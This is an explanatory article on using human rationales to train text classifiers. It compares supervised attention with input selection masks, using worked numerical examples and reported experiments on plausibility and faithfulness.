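# Supervised attention and supervised selection masks: which use of human rationales constrains a text classifier?

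## Human rationales, attention weights and selection masks

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or harmless for an online post. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Those people can also highlight the words that led them to the label, and researchers call the highlighted words a human rationale. Researchers first used rationales in training to get more accuracy from fewer examples. Later researchers also hoped that rationales would produce classifiers whose explanations people could check.

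In an invented example, an annotator labels the eight-word review "The plot is thin but I loved it" as positive and highlights "loved it". A developer can use this highlight in two different ways. With supervised attention, the model still reads all eight words, but training pushes some of its attention weights towards "loved it". With a supervised selection mask, training pushes one part of the model to select "loved it", and a second part predicts the label from the selected words alone. Either way, the user may see the same review with "loved it" in yellow.

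### From words to a label

A neural classifier starts by turning each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then computes a contextual representation for each position, a new vector that mixes in information from the other words, so that "loved" gets one vector after "I" and another after "nobody". Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, use a simple version of the steps that follow. Their model computes a score for every position, and a function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. The model multiplies each contextual representation v by its weight a and adds up the results:

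z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈

A final layer turns z into a probability for each label. Suppose that, before any training on highlights, the weights for the review are 0.30 on "loved", 0.20 on "thin", 0.10 each on "plot", "but", "I" and "it", and 0.05 each on "The" and "is". A developer who displays the two words with the largest weights as the explanation would show "loved" and "thin".

Larger networks repeat this weighting many times. BERT, a pretrained network from 2018 used in much of the work in this area, has twelve layers in its basic version, each with twelve sets of attention weights, called heads. The developer therefore has to choose which of 144 heads to supervise. BERT predicts the label from the vector at a special summary position at the start of the text. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues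 (2025) chose one head in layer 8 and trained the weights that link the summary position to each word. Their results varied little between heads, or between layers 6 and 11.

A select-then-predict model has two networks, a selector and a predictor. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) follows a 2016 design by Tao Lei and colleagues and uses a copy of BERT for each network. The selector reads the whole review and produces a mask with one entry per word, close to one for "keep" and close to zero for "drop". The predictor receives the review with a blank placeholder in every dropped position. If an eight-word review ends in "loved it" and the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1, the predictor gets six placeholders followed by "loved it". A small change in the selector usually leaves a strict yes-or-no mask unchanged, so gradient-based training has no signal for adjusting the selector.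 Carton and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation during training.

### The two training objectives

Training lowers a number called the loss. The ordinary label loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Both methods keep it and add a second term, with a weight λ that the developer sets:

- Supervised attention: loss = label loss + λ × D(t, a)
- Supervised selection mask: loss = label loss + λ × (1/L) × Σᵢ CE(rᵢ, mᵢ)

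Here r is a list with a one for each highlighted word and a zero for every other word. The target t is r rescaled to sum to one, D is a distance measure, m is the selector's mask, L is the number of words and CE is cross-entropy. When λ is zero, the highlights have no influence. The model uses them only during training and afterwards receives only the text.

The highlights are rescaled because attention weights must sum to one and the raw highlights usually do not. For the review, "loved" and "it" each get a target of 0.5 and the other six words get zero. Zhong and colleagues measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/aᵢ), which is zero only when the attention weights equal the target. With the weights above, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.06. For the same weights, mean absolute error is 0.15 and cosine distance, which compares the directions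 of the two lists, is about 0.32. This difference in scale is one reason a λ that suits one distance may be useless for another.

The target for the attention weights also differs between papers. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common choices and, in its own experiments, applies softmax to the zeros and ones. For our review, that gives "loved" and "it" about 0.24 each and every other word about 0.09. Together, the six unhighlighted words hold 52% of the weight, so a model could match this target perfectly and still place most of its attention outside the rationale. Eilertsen and colleagues take the squared error against the raw zeros and ones instead. With two highlighted words, that error can never reach zero, but it is lowest when each of them has a weight of one half.

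Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, object to using raw highlights as the attention target, because a highlight doesn't show how relevant a word is and annotators differ in what they mark. They first train a model on related tasks with plenty of labelled data to learn how highlights correspond to useful attention weights, then apply that mapping to the human highlights for the new task. They train the new classifier on the label loss plus λ times the cosine distance between its attention weights and the derived ones.

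Suppose the selection mask comes from a selector that keeps "loved" with probability 0.9, "it" and "thin" with 0.6, "I" with 0.3, "plot" and "but" with 0.2, and "The" and "is" with 0.1. The cross-entropy loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.11 for "loved" and 0.92 for "thin", and the average over the eight words is about 0.32. With a cut-off at one half, the predictor would receive "thin", "loved" and "it". Raising one word's attention weight always lowers the weight left for the others, but the cross-entropy term puts no such constraint on the selector, which can in principle keep the entire review. When no human highlights exist, Carton and colleagues replace the cross-entropy term with a penalty on the size of the mask.

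### Where the highlights come from

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced the idea with a support vector machine. In its linear form, this classifier gives each vocabulary word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words present. One of the three researchers highlighted an average of between eight and nine phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews. Under the guidelines, highlights were to be words that would tell someone whether to see the film, such as the sample "the romance was enchanting".

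For every highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example, the same review with that phrase deleted. Training then required the classifier to be less sure of the contrast example than of the original, by a margin μ. For a positive review:

score(review) − score(review without the phrase) ≥ μ

The classifier could violate the requirement but would incur a penalty, as support vector machines generally can with their training constraints. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking the rationales roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four people timed.

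In a side experiment in the same paper, Zaidan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with parts deleted and tested them on whole reviews. Deleting the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, and keeping only those phrases lowered it more. This suggests that the rest of a review carries usable information about its label. It does not show that the unhighlighted text held more of the evidence, because the mismatch between training fragments and whole test reviews may also have lowered accuracy.

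Later datasets extended highlighting to other tasks. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven of them into a common benchmark, and four of the seven recur throughout this literature. The last column gives the average share of a training text that annotators highlighted.

| Dataset | Task | What annotators highlighted | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Phrases | 9% |
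| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia text support or refute a claim? | Sentences | 20% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | The sentences needed to answer | 17% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | Single words | 27% |

The rules for marking words in e-SNLI depended on the label. Annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence for entailment, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For the neutral label, they could mark words only in the second sentence.

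Human rationales also rarely include all the evidence. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything. When DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the supporting evidence in 50 film reviews, the highlights covered 19% of the text, compared with 7% under the original instructions. Annotators disagree about what to mark, too. HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts that researchers often use for supervised attention, has three annotators per post. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report an agreement of 0.49 on its highlights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Developers usually combine the highlights by majority vote or averaging, so the target in the loss may be a rationale that no single annotator gave.

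### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility and faithfulness are easily confused. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation agrees with human rationales or convinces people. Faithfulness is the degree to which it shows what the model relied on. Plausibility is easy to measure. If the model displays "thin" and "loved" where the annotator chose "loved it", the two sets share one word out of three, an overlap of 0.33, and DeYoung and colleagues count a match only above 0.5. Supervised attention could raise the overlap to 1, but its loss trains the attention to match the annotator's choice, so the improved score is no evidence that the prediction now depends on "loved it".

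For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues use two measures. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the whole text:

- comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the explanation)
- sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(explanation alone)

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the whole review and displays "loved it" as its rationale. Without those words, the review reads "The plot is thin but I" and the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With "loved it" alone, the probability is 0.96, so sufficiency is −0.06. By convention, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Attention weights are continuous, so an evaluator must first convert them into a set of words, for instance by taking as many top-weighted words as annotators highlight on average in that dataset.

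Under the convention, a sufficiency of −0.06 is better than zero, but it is negative because the omitted words, presumably including "thin", had been lowering the probability. Those words affected the prediction even though they were outside the explanation. Eilertsen and colleagues report a sufficiency of −0.013 for their model on HateXplain and attribute such values to the model being less distracted by the context, which implies that the context had an effect. Even when sufficiency is exactly zero, the omitted words may have affected the prediction, because the effects of "thin" and "but" could cancel out.

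Both measures also feed the model texts unlike those it trained on, such as "The plot is thin but I". If the probability drops by 0.60, part of the drop may come from the loss of "loved it" and part from the model's erratic behaviour on a broken sentence, and the score cannot separate them. Zaidan and colleagues warned in 2007 that ungrammatical leftovers could disrupt systems with more complex features than theirs. Their own classifier avoided the problem because it added up fixed word weights, so deleting one word did not change the weights of the others.

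Carton and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained BERT on whole texts and then tested it on the human rationales alone. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC but fell from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI. On all three datasets they tried, replacing the missing words with placeholders gave lower accuracy than deleting them, although the remaining words were the same. When they trained BERT on both whole texts and rationales, so that its training included fragments, the gap between deletion and placeholders almost disappeared, and accuracy on the e-SNLI rationales rose to nearly 100%.

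Carton and colleagues suspect that the last figure is inflated by label leakage, meaning that the choice of highlighted words reveals the label beyond what the words themselves say. Under the e-SNLI rules, if every highlighted word is in the second sentence, the label can only be neutral, whatever the words are. So testing with a model that has never trained on fragments probably underestimates how much information a rationale contains, and testing with one that has may overestimate it. Carton and colleagues place the true value somewhere in between, a range of about 25 percentage points for e-SNLI.

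A more direct test is to keep the displayed explanation fixed, change a word outside it, and check whether the prediction changes. For example, if the screen shows "loved it" as the reason for a positive label, someone could edit the review to call the plot "dreadful" instead of "thin".

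## What each design lets the predictor read

A word outside the displayed explanation can affect the prediction only if the network contains a path from that word to the output. Whether a path exists depends on the order in which the network mixes, weights and discards its inputs, so anyone who knows the architecture can check for one without running an experiment. Supervised attention leaves these paths open, while a selection mask closes them if it is applied before the network mixes information across words.

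### The path through a highlighted word

Another invented review, of a film by the studio Acme, reads "Acme made a dull film". Its label is negative and the human rationale is "dull". The encoder is the part of the network that computes a contextual vector for each word. The final layer turns the weighted sum of these vectors into a score s, with P(negative) = 1/(1 + eˢ), so a negative score favours the negative label.

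Suppose that "dull" on its own is worth a score of −0.2. While mixing in information from the other words, the encoder also adds −2.0 to the representation of "dull" because the studio is Acme. Training has moved all the attention to "dull", so the other four words have a weight of zero:

s = 1 × (−0.2 − 2.0) = −2.2, which gives P(negative) = 0.90

The attention matches its target exactly, so the attention loss is ln(1/1) = 0. The user sees "dull" highlighted, as the annotator marked it. But if we replace the studio name with one the encoder gives no score, s becomes −0.2 and P(negative) falls to 0.55. Most of the model's confidence therefore came from the original studio name, which had no attention weight.

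If a mask on the input keeps only "dull", the encoder receives blanks in the other four positions and has no −2.0 to add, so P(negative) is 0.55 from the start.

A derivative shows why the attention loss misses the problem. Let xⱼ be the input for an unhighlighted word, and treat the vectors as single numbers for simplicity. A small change in xⱼ changes the weighted sum z at the rate

∂z/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ ∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ

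Reducing the weight aⱼ to zero removes only the term for the word's own position from the first sum. "Acme" still has an effect through the term for "dull", which has the largest possible weight. A word can also change how much attention the other words get, and the second sum covers this effect.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that a contextual representation may encode any or all of the other words, so a weight on it measures the importance of an unknown mixture. They therefore call it misleading to display such weights as a heatmap over the original words.

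Training can even favour the path through "dull". The label loss for this review is −ln 0.90, or 0.11, if the encoder uses the studio name, and −ln 0.55, or 0.60, if it does not. The attention loss is zero in both cases, so the network that uses the name has the lower total loss whatever the value of λ. If most reviews of Acme films in the training data are negative, the two objectives together reward the network for using the name. This example shows only that the path exists and that training may favour it. Experiments are needed to measure how much real models use it.

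The same path can also reverse a label. Suppose that in "Acme made a fine film", "fine" adds 0.2 to the score and the studio name subtracts 2.0. The score is then −1.8 and P(negative) is 0.86, so the label is negative and the screen shows "fine" as the reason. Without the studio name's contribution, P(negative) is 0.45 and the label is positive.

### More paths in a transformer

BERT is a transformer, so every position has its own list of attention weights in every head. The review's five words and the summary position make six positions. Across 144 heads, that gives 864 lists, not counting those for the marker that BERT puts at the end of a text. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised the summary position in one head, which constrains one of these lists.

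"Acme" then has several routes to the output. The position for "dull" can take in the name in layer 1 and pass it to the summary position through the supervised head in layer 8. The summary position can also attend to "Acme" directly in layer 3, where no loss discourages it. That information survives because of residual connections, which add each layer's result to the vector that came in:

new vector = old vector + what this layer computes

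Any information the summary position picked up in layer 3 is therefore still part of the sum after layer 8. The other eleven heads in layer 8 and all the heads in layers 9 to 12 can also carry information to that position.

Supervising top-layer attention does not directly constrain the layers below it. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) call top-layer attention a local attribution method because it reflects a single layer, and their experiments suggest that reliance on unhighlighted words can persist in lower layers. They also supervise attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. This makes it harder for a network to meet the target without changing its lower layers, although rollout ignores the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

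A developer could block "Acme" through attention alone only by setting the attention weight on it to exactly zero for every remaining position, in every head and layer, which is one way to build an input mask.

### What an input mask guarantees

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) builds such a mask for images, using small image regions instead of words. In each layer of the predictor, the mask adds −∞ to the attention score of every pair of positions in which at least one is outside the selection, so softmax gives that pair a weight of exactly zero. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) likewise applies the same binary mask at every head of every layer in a text classifier.

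The mask keeps removed words out at every layer. Before the first layer, the vector for "dull" contains only that word and its position. The first layer computes an update from the kept positions alone and adds it to the old vector, so the result still contains only kept words. The same is true of every later layer. The residual connections at kept positions cannot carry "Acme" forward because the name never entered those vectors.

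Developers can also mask the words before the first layer. *Breaking Free from MMI* gives the standard formula, in which the model multiplies each word by its mask entry, zero or one. The placeholders that Carton and colleagues use follow a similar formula:

input at position i = mᵢeᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)e_blank

Here eᵢ is the vector for word i. When mᵢ is zero, the result is e_blank, whatever the word was. Jain and colleagues use the simplest design. They extract the selected text and train a separate classifier on it, so the classifier never receives the rest.

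The guarantee can now be stated exactly. Take two texts for which the selector returns the same mask, and which have the same words in every kept position. The predictor receives identical inputs and must give identical outputs. Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Forward Once*, use the name "certification of exclusion" for this property and express it as a conditional probability:

P(y | Z, X) = P(y | Z)

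Once the selected text Z is fixed, the full text X has no further effect on the model's output y. As long as the mask keeps only "dull", replacing "Acme" with any other word would leave P(negative) at 0.55. This holds however complicated the predictor is. Showing it requires no deletion test, so the problem of broken sentences doesn't arise. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report no comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores for models of this kind.

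The guarantee holds only for the text the mask is applied to. For tasks with a question, such as BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages), Paranjape and colleagues mask the passage and leave the question whole. The predictor could therefore answer from the question alone without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only which words are in the dropped positions, not how many positions are dropped. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* that adding a sentence shifts the positions of the remaining words, which may disturb the predictor even when the mask drops the new sentence.

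### Conditions for the guarantee

A mask limits what the predictor reads only if it is applied before the network mixes information between words. Aniraj and colleagues distinguish early masking, which restricts the predictor's input, from late masking, which multiplies features the network has already computed from the whole input. A late mask that keeps only the representation of "dull" also keeps the −2.0 that "Acme" contributed to it, so P(negative) is 0.90 again. The usual notation m ⊙ x, meaning "multiply each element by its mask entry", can describe either design, so readers have to check whether x stands for the words or for their contextual representations.

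The mask must also be binary at test time. Suppose the entry for "Acme" is 0.1 and the word's effect shrinks in proportion. The score is then −0.2 + 0.1 × (−2.0) = −0.4, and P(negative) is 0.60 instead of 0.55. A small entry also doesn't limit the effect, because if training makes the weights along this path ten times larger, the score returns to −2.2.

Some models use fractional masks only during training. At test time, Paranjape and colleagues keep the highest-scoring sentences, a fixed share of the total, and drop the rest. Aniraj and colleagues use binary masks for predictions during both training and testing, and use fractional masks only to compute the gradients.

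Finally, the selector and the predictor must not share representations. DeYoung and colleagues state this condition in a footnote to their claim that such models are faithful by construction. The selector reads the whole review, so its vector for "dull" may contain information about the studio name, and a predictor that reused the vector would receive that information too.

The selector and the predictor can share weights without giving the predictor access to the dropped words. In *FR* (2022), both use the same encoder, but the model replaces each dropped word with a blank whose vector is all zeros. If the encoder processes the masked text afresh, the new vectors contain nothing from that review's dropped words.

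### What the guarantee leaves open

An input mask restricts the predictor to the words it keeps, but the predictor may not use all of them. If the mask keeps "a dull film", the prediction may rest entirely on "film". DeYoung and colleagues go a little further when they write that the construction reveals which snippets the predictor used. Jain and colleagues write, more carefully, that only the extracted words can have contributed.

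The mask also limits the predictor only to the extent that it leaves words out. Paranjape and colleagues mention the extreme case, a mask of all ones, which leaves the input unchanged. A mask that selects whole sentences would have the same effect on "Acme made a dull film", because the review is a single sentence. The studio name would reach the predictor, and P(negative) could return to 0.90 even though the guarantee still holds.

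The selected words also don't show why they were selected. For example, a selector that may keep one word of "Acme made a dull but gripping film" might keep "dull" when the studio is Acme and "gripping" otherwise. If "gripping" is worth +1.0, P(negative) is 0.55 for Acme and 0.27 for any other studio. The studio name reverses the label even though the predictor never reads it. Someone who saw only the Acme version would have no reason to suspect the name, though comparing the two versions would show that the highlight had moved.

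This does not contradict the guarantee, which applies only while the mask stays the same. The guarantee covers only the predictor, but the full system also includes a selector that reads the whole input. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this. They choose the words using importance scores from another model and state that those scores need not be faithful to anything. Label leakage also remains possible.

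### Designs in between

Several designs display a few words and give the rest a zero or a low score, so a user could easily mistake them for input masks. The table sorts these designs by where the weights or zeros act.

| Design | Where the weights or zeros act | Can "Acme" affect the output when the explanation shows only "dull"? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised attention | Contextual representations | Yes |
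| Sparse attention with exact zeros | Contextual representations | Yes |
| Mask inside the network | Contextual representations, from some layer onwards | Yes, through the earlier layers |
| Mask beside a full-context classifier | Nowhere in the classifier | Yes |
| Fractional input mask | Word vectors | Yes |
| Attention over separately encoded sentences | One vector per sentence | Yes, if both words are in the same sentence; otherwise it depends on the weights |
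| Binary input mask | Word vectors | Only by changing the mask |

Softmax never produces an exact zero from finite scores, so ordinary attention can only approach the weights in the "dull" example. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, can produce exact zeros. It chooses the weights closest to the raw scores, provided that none are negative and they sum to one. For two words with scores of 2 and 0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0.

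In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) argue that these zeros differ from a mask on the input because they apply to internal representations, each of which draws on a range of words. A zero for "Acme" removes the vector at that position but leaves the information about "Acme" in the vector for "dull". They also suspect that forcing attention onto fewer positions leads the encoder to spread information across the representations, which would make the words with nonzero weights a worse guide to which input words affect the prediction.

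Masks inside the network can delete a word after the predictor has already read it. Jiang and colleagues designed their 2023 model to classify and explain in a single pass through BERT. The first layers keep every word so that the network can draw on the whole text. Later layers delete words, and the ones left at the end serve as the explanation. The prediction comes from the summary position, which is never deleted and can take in information from "Acme" before the deletions begin. Jiang and colleagues write that the model relies on the full text, and that its rationale supports the prediction without producing it.

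In *MARE*, Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024) present a follow-up model that deletes words more thoroughly than their earlier attention-based method, in which a deleted position could still take in information from the remaining words. The new model blocks attention to and from the deleted position and sets its vector to zeros. But deletion starts only at layer 9, so erasing the "Acme" position there does not remove what "dull" absorbed from it in the layers below.

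Other models produce a mask that the classifier never uses. Chen and colleagues include a full-context model with an extra output layer that learns to predict the human rationale. Its rationale loss is the same kind of cross-entropy as in a supervised selection mask, but the model predicts the label from the whole text, including words outside the predicted rationale. A reader therefore cannot identify a paper's design from the loss function alone.

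Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, deliberately separate the mask from classification by having their model classify the unaltered text. The model also outputs a fractional mask for each label. To train the mask, they blend each word towards a blank, much as in Carton and colleagues' formula, and run the result through the same model. The loss is lower when the kept text yields the correct label and the removed text does not.

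They argue that a selector can determine its predictor's answer, whereas a mask trained their way has to explain a decision the classifier makes anyway. This avoids the problem of the selector in the "gripping" example. It may also expose some hidden dependence. For example, if "Acme" alone is enough for the model to predict "negative", the loss pushes the mask to include it. But training only encourages this, and the architecture doesn't stop the classifier from using a word with a mask value near zero.

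Requiring exact quotation doesn't limit what the predictor reads either. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) describes a system that assesses suicide risk in online posts and copies its evidence word for word from the post. The copying rule prevents invented evidence, but the risk model can still read the full post. The paper therefore claims that the evidence is verbatim, but not that it caused the prediction.

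Attention over separately encoded sentences comes closest to an input mask. If the review is split into "Acme made this film. It is dull." and the encoder processes each sentence alone, the vector for the second sentence cannot contain the studio name. Putting all the attention on that vector therefore gives P(negative) = 0.55. Softmax would leave some weight on the first sentence, and even a weight of 0.05 would add −2.0 if that sentence's score were −40. Sparsemax can set that weight to zero. If each sentence's attention score also depends only on that sentence, changing the first sentence has no effect while its weight stays at zero. This is equivalent to an input mask over sentences, although the encoder still mixes information between words within a sentence.

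Separate encoding can also narrow the possible reasons for a selection. DeYoung and colleagues describe a pipeline whose selector processes one sentence at a time and predicts whether it belongs to the rationale. "Acme" in the first sentence then cannot affect whether the selector keeps "It is dull." However, the selector has to classify that sentence without the context that shows what "it" refers to.

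## Training experiments with supervised attention

Researchers who train classifiers with supervised attention usually report accuracy and how well the attention weights agree with the human highlights. A few also ask people which explanations they prefer. None of these results measures what a prediction depends on. The network in the Acme example would do well on all of them, although most of its confidence comes from the studio name. Accuracy can still give indirect evidence of whether a classifier relies on a particular shortcut if researchers build a test set on which that shortcut fails.

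### Sentence weights learned from rationales

The first neural text classifier to learn from rationales put its weights on whole sentences. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, encoded each sentence separately with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over neighbouring words and keeps each filter's strongest response. They trained the model in two stages. First, a sentence classifier learned to sort sentences into positive rationales, negative rationales and neutral sentences. Then the model learned to label whole documents from a weighted sum of the sentence vectors x:

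document vector = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weight wⱼ is the probability that sentence j is a positive rationale or the probability that it is a negative one, whichever is larger. Zhang and colleagues call this a form of supervised attention, although their weights don't have to sum to one.

They compared this model with one that gives every sentence the same weight and one that learns attention from the document labels alone. Four of their five datasets contain medical articles of about 300 sentences each, and the task is to judge whether a clinical trial's methods put its results at risk of bias. The fifth is the film review set of Zaidan and colleagues. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

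| Task | Equal weights | Attention without rationales | Weights from rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of patients | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Concealment of the assignment | 72.9 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 74.2 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 63.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| Film reviews | 87.1 | 86.7 | 90.4 |

Training with rationales scored 2.2 to 6.3 points higher than ordinary attention, and the two methods' ranges over five repetitions never overlapped. The gain was largest on the smallest medical dataset, which had 2,706 articles. Ordinary attention did slightly worse than equal weights on two of the five tasks, so weighting sentences was not enough by itself. But the gain from rationales may not come only from better weights, because training the sentence classifier also shapes the word vectors and filters from which the document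 classifier starts. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that when the model labels a document positive, the sentences with the highest positive-rationale probabilities are "by construction" those it relied on most. They didn't test this by deleting or changing sentences, and it doesn't follow from the formula. The final layer gives each sentence vector a value for or against the label, and the sentence contributes that value multiplied by its weight. A sentence with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.5 contributes 0.45, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a value of 3 contributes 0.9. Small weights also add up. In a 300-sentence article, 299 sentences with a weight of 0.02 each have a combined weight of 5.98, compared with 0.9 for a single strong rationale.

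Their architecture would support a more accurate explanation than the one they display. The network encodes and weights each sentence independently, so the document's score before the final softmax is an exact sum of contributions from each sentence. Displaying each sentence's weight multiplied by its value, instead of the weight alone, would show users how much that sentence added to the score. The score can't be split this way in models that supervise attention over contextual word representations.

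### Which explanations people preferred

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to compare explanations from the sentence-weighting model and its ordinary-attention counterpart. They trained both models on the 1,800 annotated film reviews and tested them on 200 others. In the best of several runs, the model trained on rationales reached 90.0% accuracy and the ordinary-attention model reached 88.5%.

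The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker saw a review's label and two copies of the review, one for each model, with that model's three most heavily weighted sentences highlighted. The worker chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered that they were equal. Strout and colleagues used only the 166 reviews that both models had labelled correctly. They discarded the answers of workers who failed a control question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree.

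Workers preferred the sentences from the rationale-trained model for 43.47% of the reviews and those from ordinary attention for 20.48%, and they rated the two equal for 36.14%. Ordinary attention was still a reasonable baseline, since workers preferred its sentences to three randomly chosen ones by 57.23% to 15.66%. The two models often chose different sentences. They had none of their three sentences in common for a third of the test reviews, and they agreed on the top sentence for only 18.6%.

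In the published examples, ordinary attention tends to pick sentences about the plot, while the rationale-trained model picks verdicts such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". A verdict supports the label better than a plot sentence does, and the workers judged how well the highlights supported the label. They saw the review, the label and the highlights, but no information about how either model reached its prediction. If a model had learned that plots about prestigious families go with good reviews, a highlighted plot sentence would explain its prediction more faithfully, but the workers would still prefer the verdict.

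Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both models got wrong. The reported accuracies imply there were only nine, too few for a firm conclusion. In these reviews, the rationale-trained model tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. If this pattern held generally, the explanations that people prefer would also make mistakes harder to notice.

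### Supervised attention in language inference

e-SNLI is a language inference dataset in which the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Models trained on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, because annotators wrote contradictions and entailments in recognisably different ways. This known shortcut makes the task useful for testing whether supervised attention changes which parts of the input a model uses.

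In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on about 550,000 SNLI pairs. They supervised the attention from the summary position in three of the last layer's twelve heads. They chose the three that helped most when supervised alone, which worked better than supervising all twelve. Their targets combined the highlighted words with the content words of the annotators' written explanations. The table gives average accuracies in per cent over 25 training runs.

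| Test set | Contents | No supervision | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs like those in training | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Pairs from another dataset | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Pairs from another dataset | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | Pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
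| ANLI | Pairs that people designed to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the gain on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. On ANLI, both models do about as well as guessing among three labels. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, below the model with no supervision, so the benefit came from which words were given weight, not from the extra training term. With DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, supervision raised accuracy from 92.59% to 92.69%.

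Supervision changed agreement with the highlights far more than accuracy. Stacey and colleagues applied a cut-off to the attention weights to predict which words annotators had highlighted, and scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of highlighted words found. Supervision raised F1 from 49.8 to 69.1 for hypotheses and from almost zero to 56.9 for premises. The premise score started so low because the unsupervised attention put little weight on the premise. In the layer just below the supervised one, the share of attention on the premise also rose, from 31.1% to 54.8%, even though the loss didn't supervise that layer.

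The result on SNLI-hard is the closest to evidence about what the model relies on. If the model had stopped relying on the hypothesis alone, its accuracy on these pairs should have moved towards its accuracy on SNLI as a whole. The gap narrowed only from 10.4 to 10.0 points. Some of the gap may be due to other difficulties in the hard pairs, but the change is small compared with the shift in attention. A model can evidently attend much more to the premise and still give nearly the same answers.

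One of their published examples shows the same thing in a single pair. The supervised model attended most to "grin" in the premise and "happy" in the hypothesis, and the annotator had explained that a person must be happy to have a big grin. But the model still wrongly labeled the pair neutral, as the unsupervised model had. A user who saw those two words highlighted would see the right evidence next to a label that doesn't follow from it.

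### Learning what attention should look like

Stacey and colleagues gave the highlighted words equal attention targets, then averaged the targets from the two kinds of explanation. Bao and colleagues had already objected to equal targets in 2018, partly because annotators don't choose highlights to suit a particular network. In one of their examples, an annotator justified a hotel's cleanliness rating by highlighting "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". Their method concentrated attention on "cleanest", "rooms", "clean" and "bathroom".

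The highlight has twelve words, so an equal target gives each of them 1/12. If the best attention were spread evenly over the four content words, its cosine similarity to the target would be 4/(√12 × √4), or 0.58, and the cosine distance would be 0.42. The target would therefore be far from the best attention for the network even though the annotator had highlighted exactly the right phrase.

To check that better attention targets than human highlights exist, Bao and colleagues trained attention-based classifiers on large sets of labelled hotel reviews, between about 14,000 and 150,000 for each task. They called the resulting attention weights oracle attention and used them as targets when training a new classifier on only 200 labelled reviews. Its accuracy averaged 89.98% over three hotel tasks, compared with 85.22% for a classifier trained directly on the human highlights. But a developer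 with enough labelled data to compute oracle attention doesn't need highlights. Bao and colleagues' method, R2A (for "rationales to attention"), therefore learns on other tasks how to map highlights to attention.

### The three parts of R2A

The data-rich source tasks used beer reviews with separate ratings for look, aroma and palate. Each task had 30,000 to 43,000 training reviews. Bao and colleagues trained R2A's three parts together.

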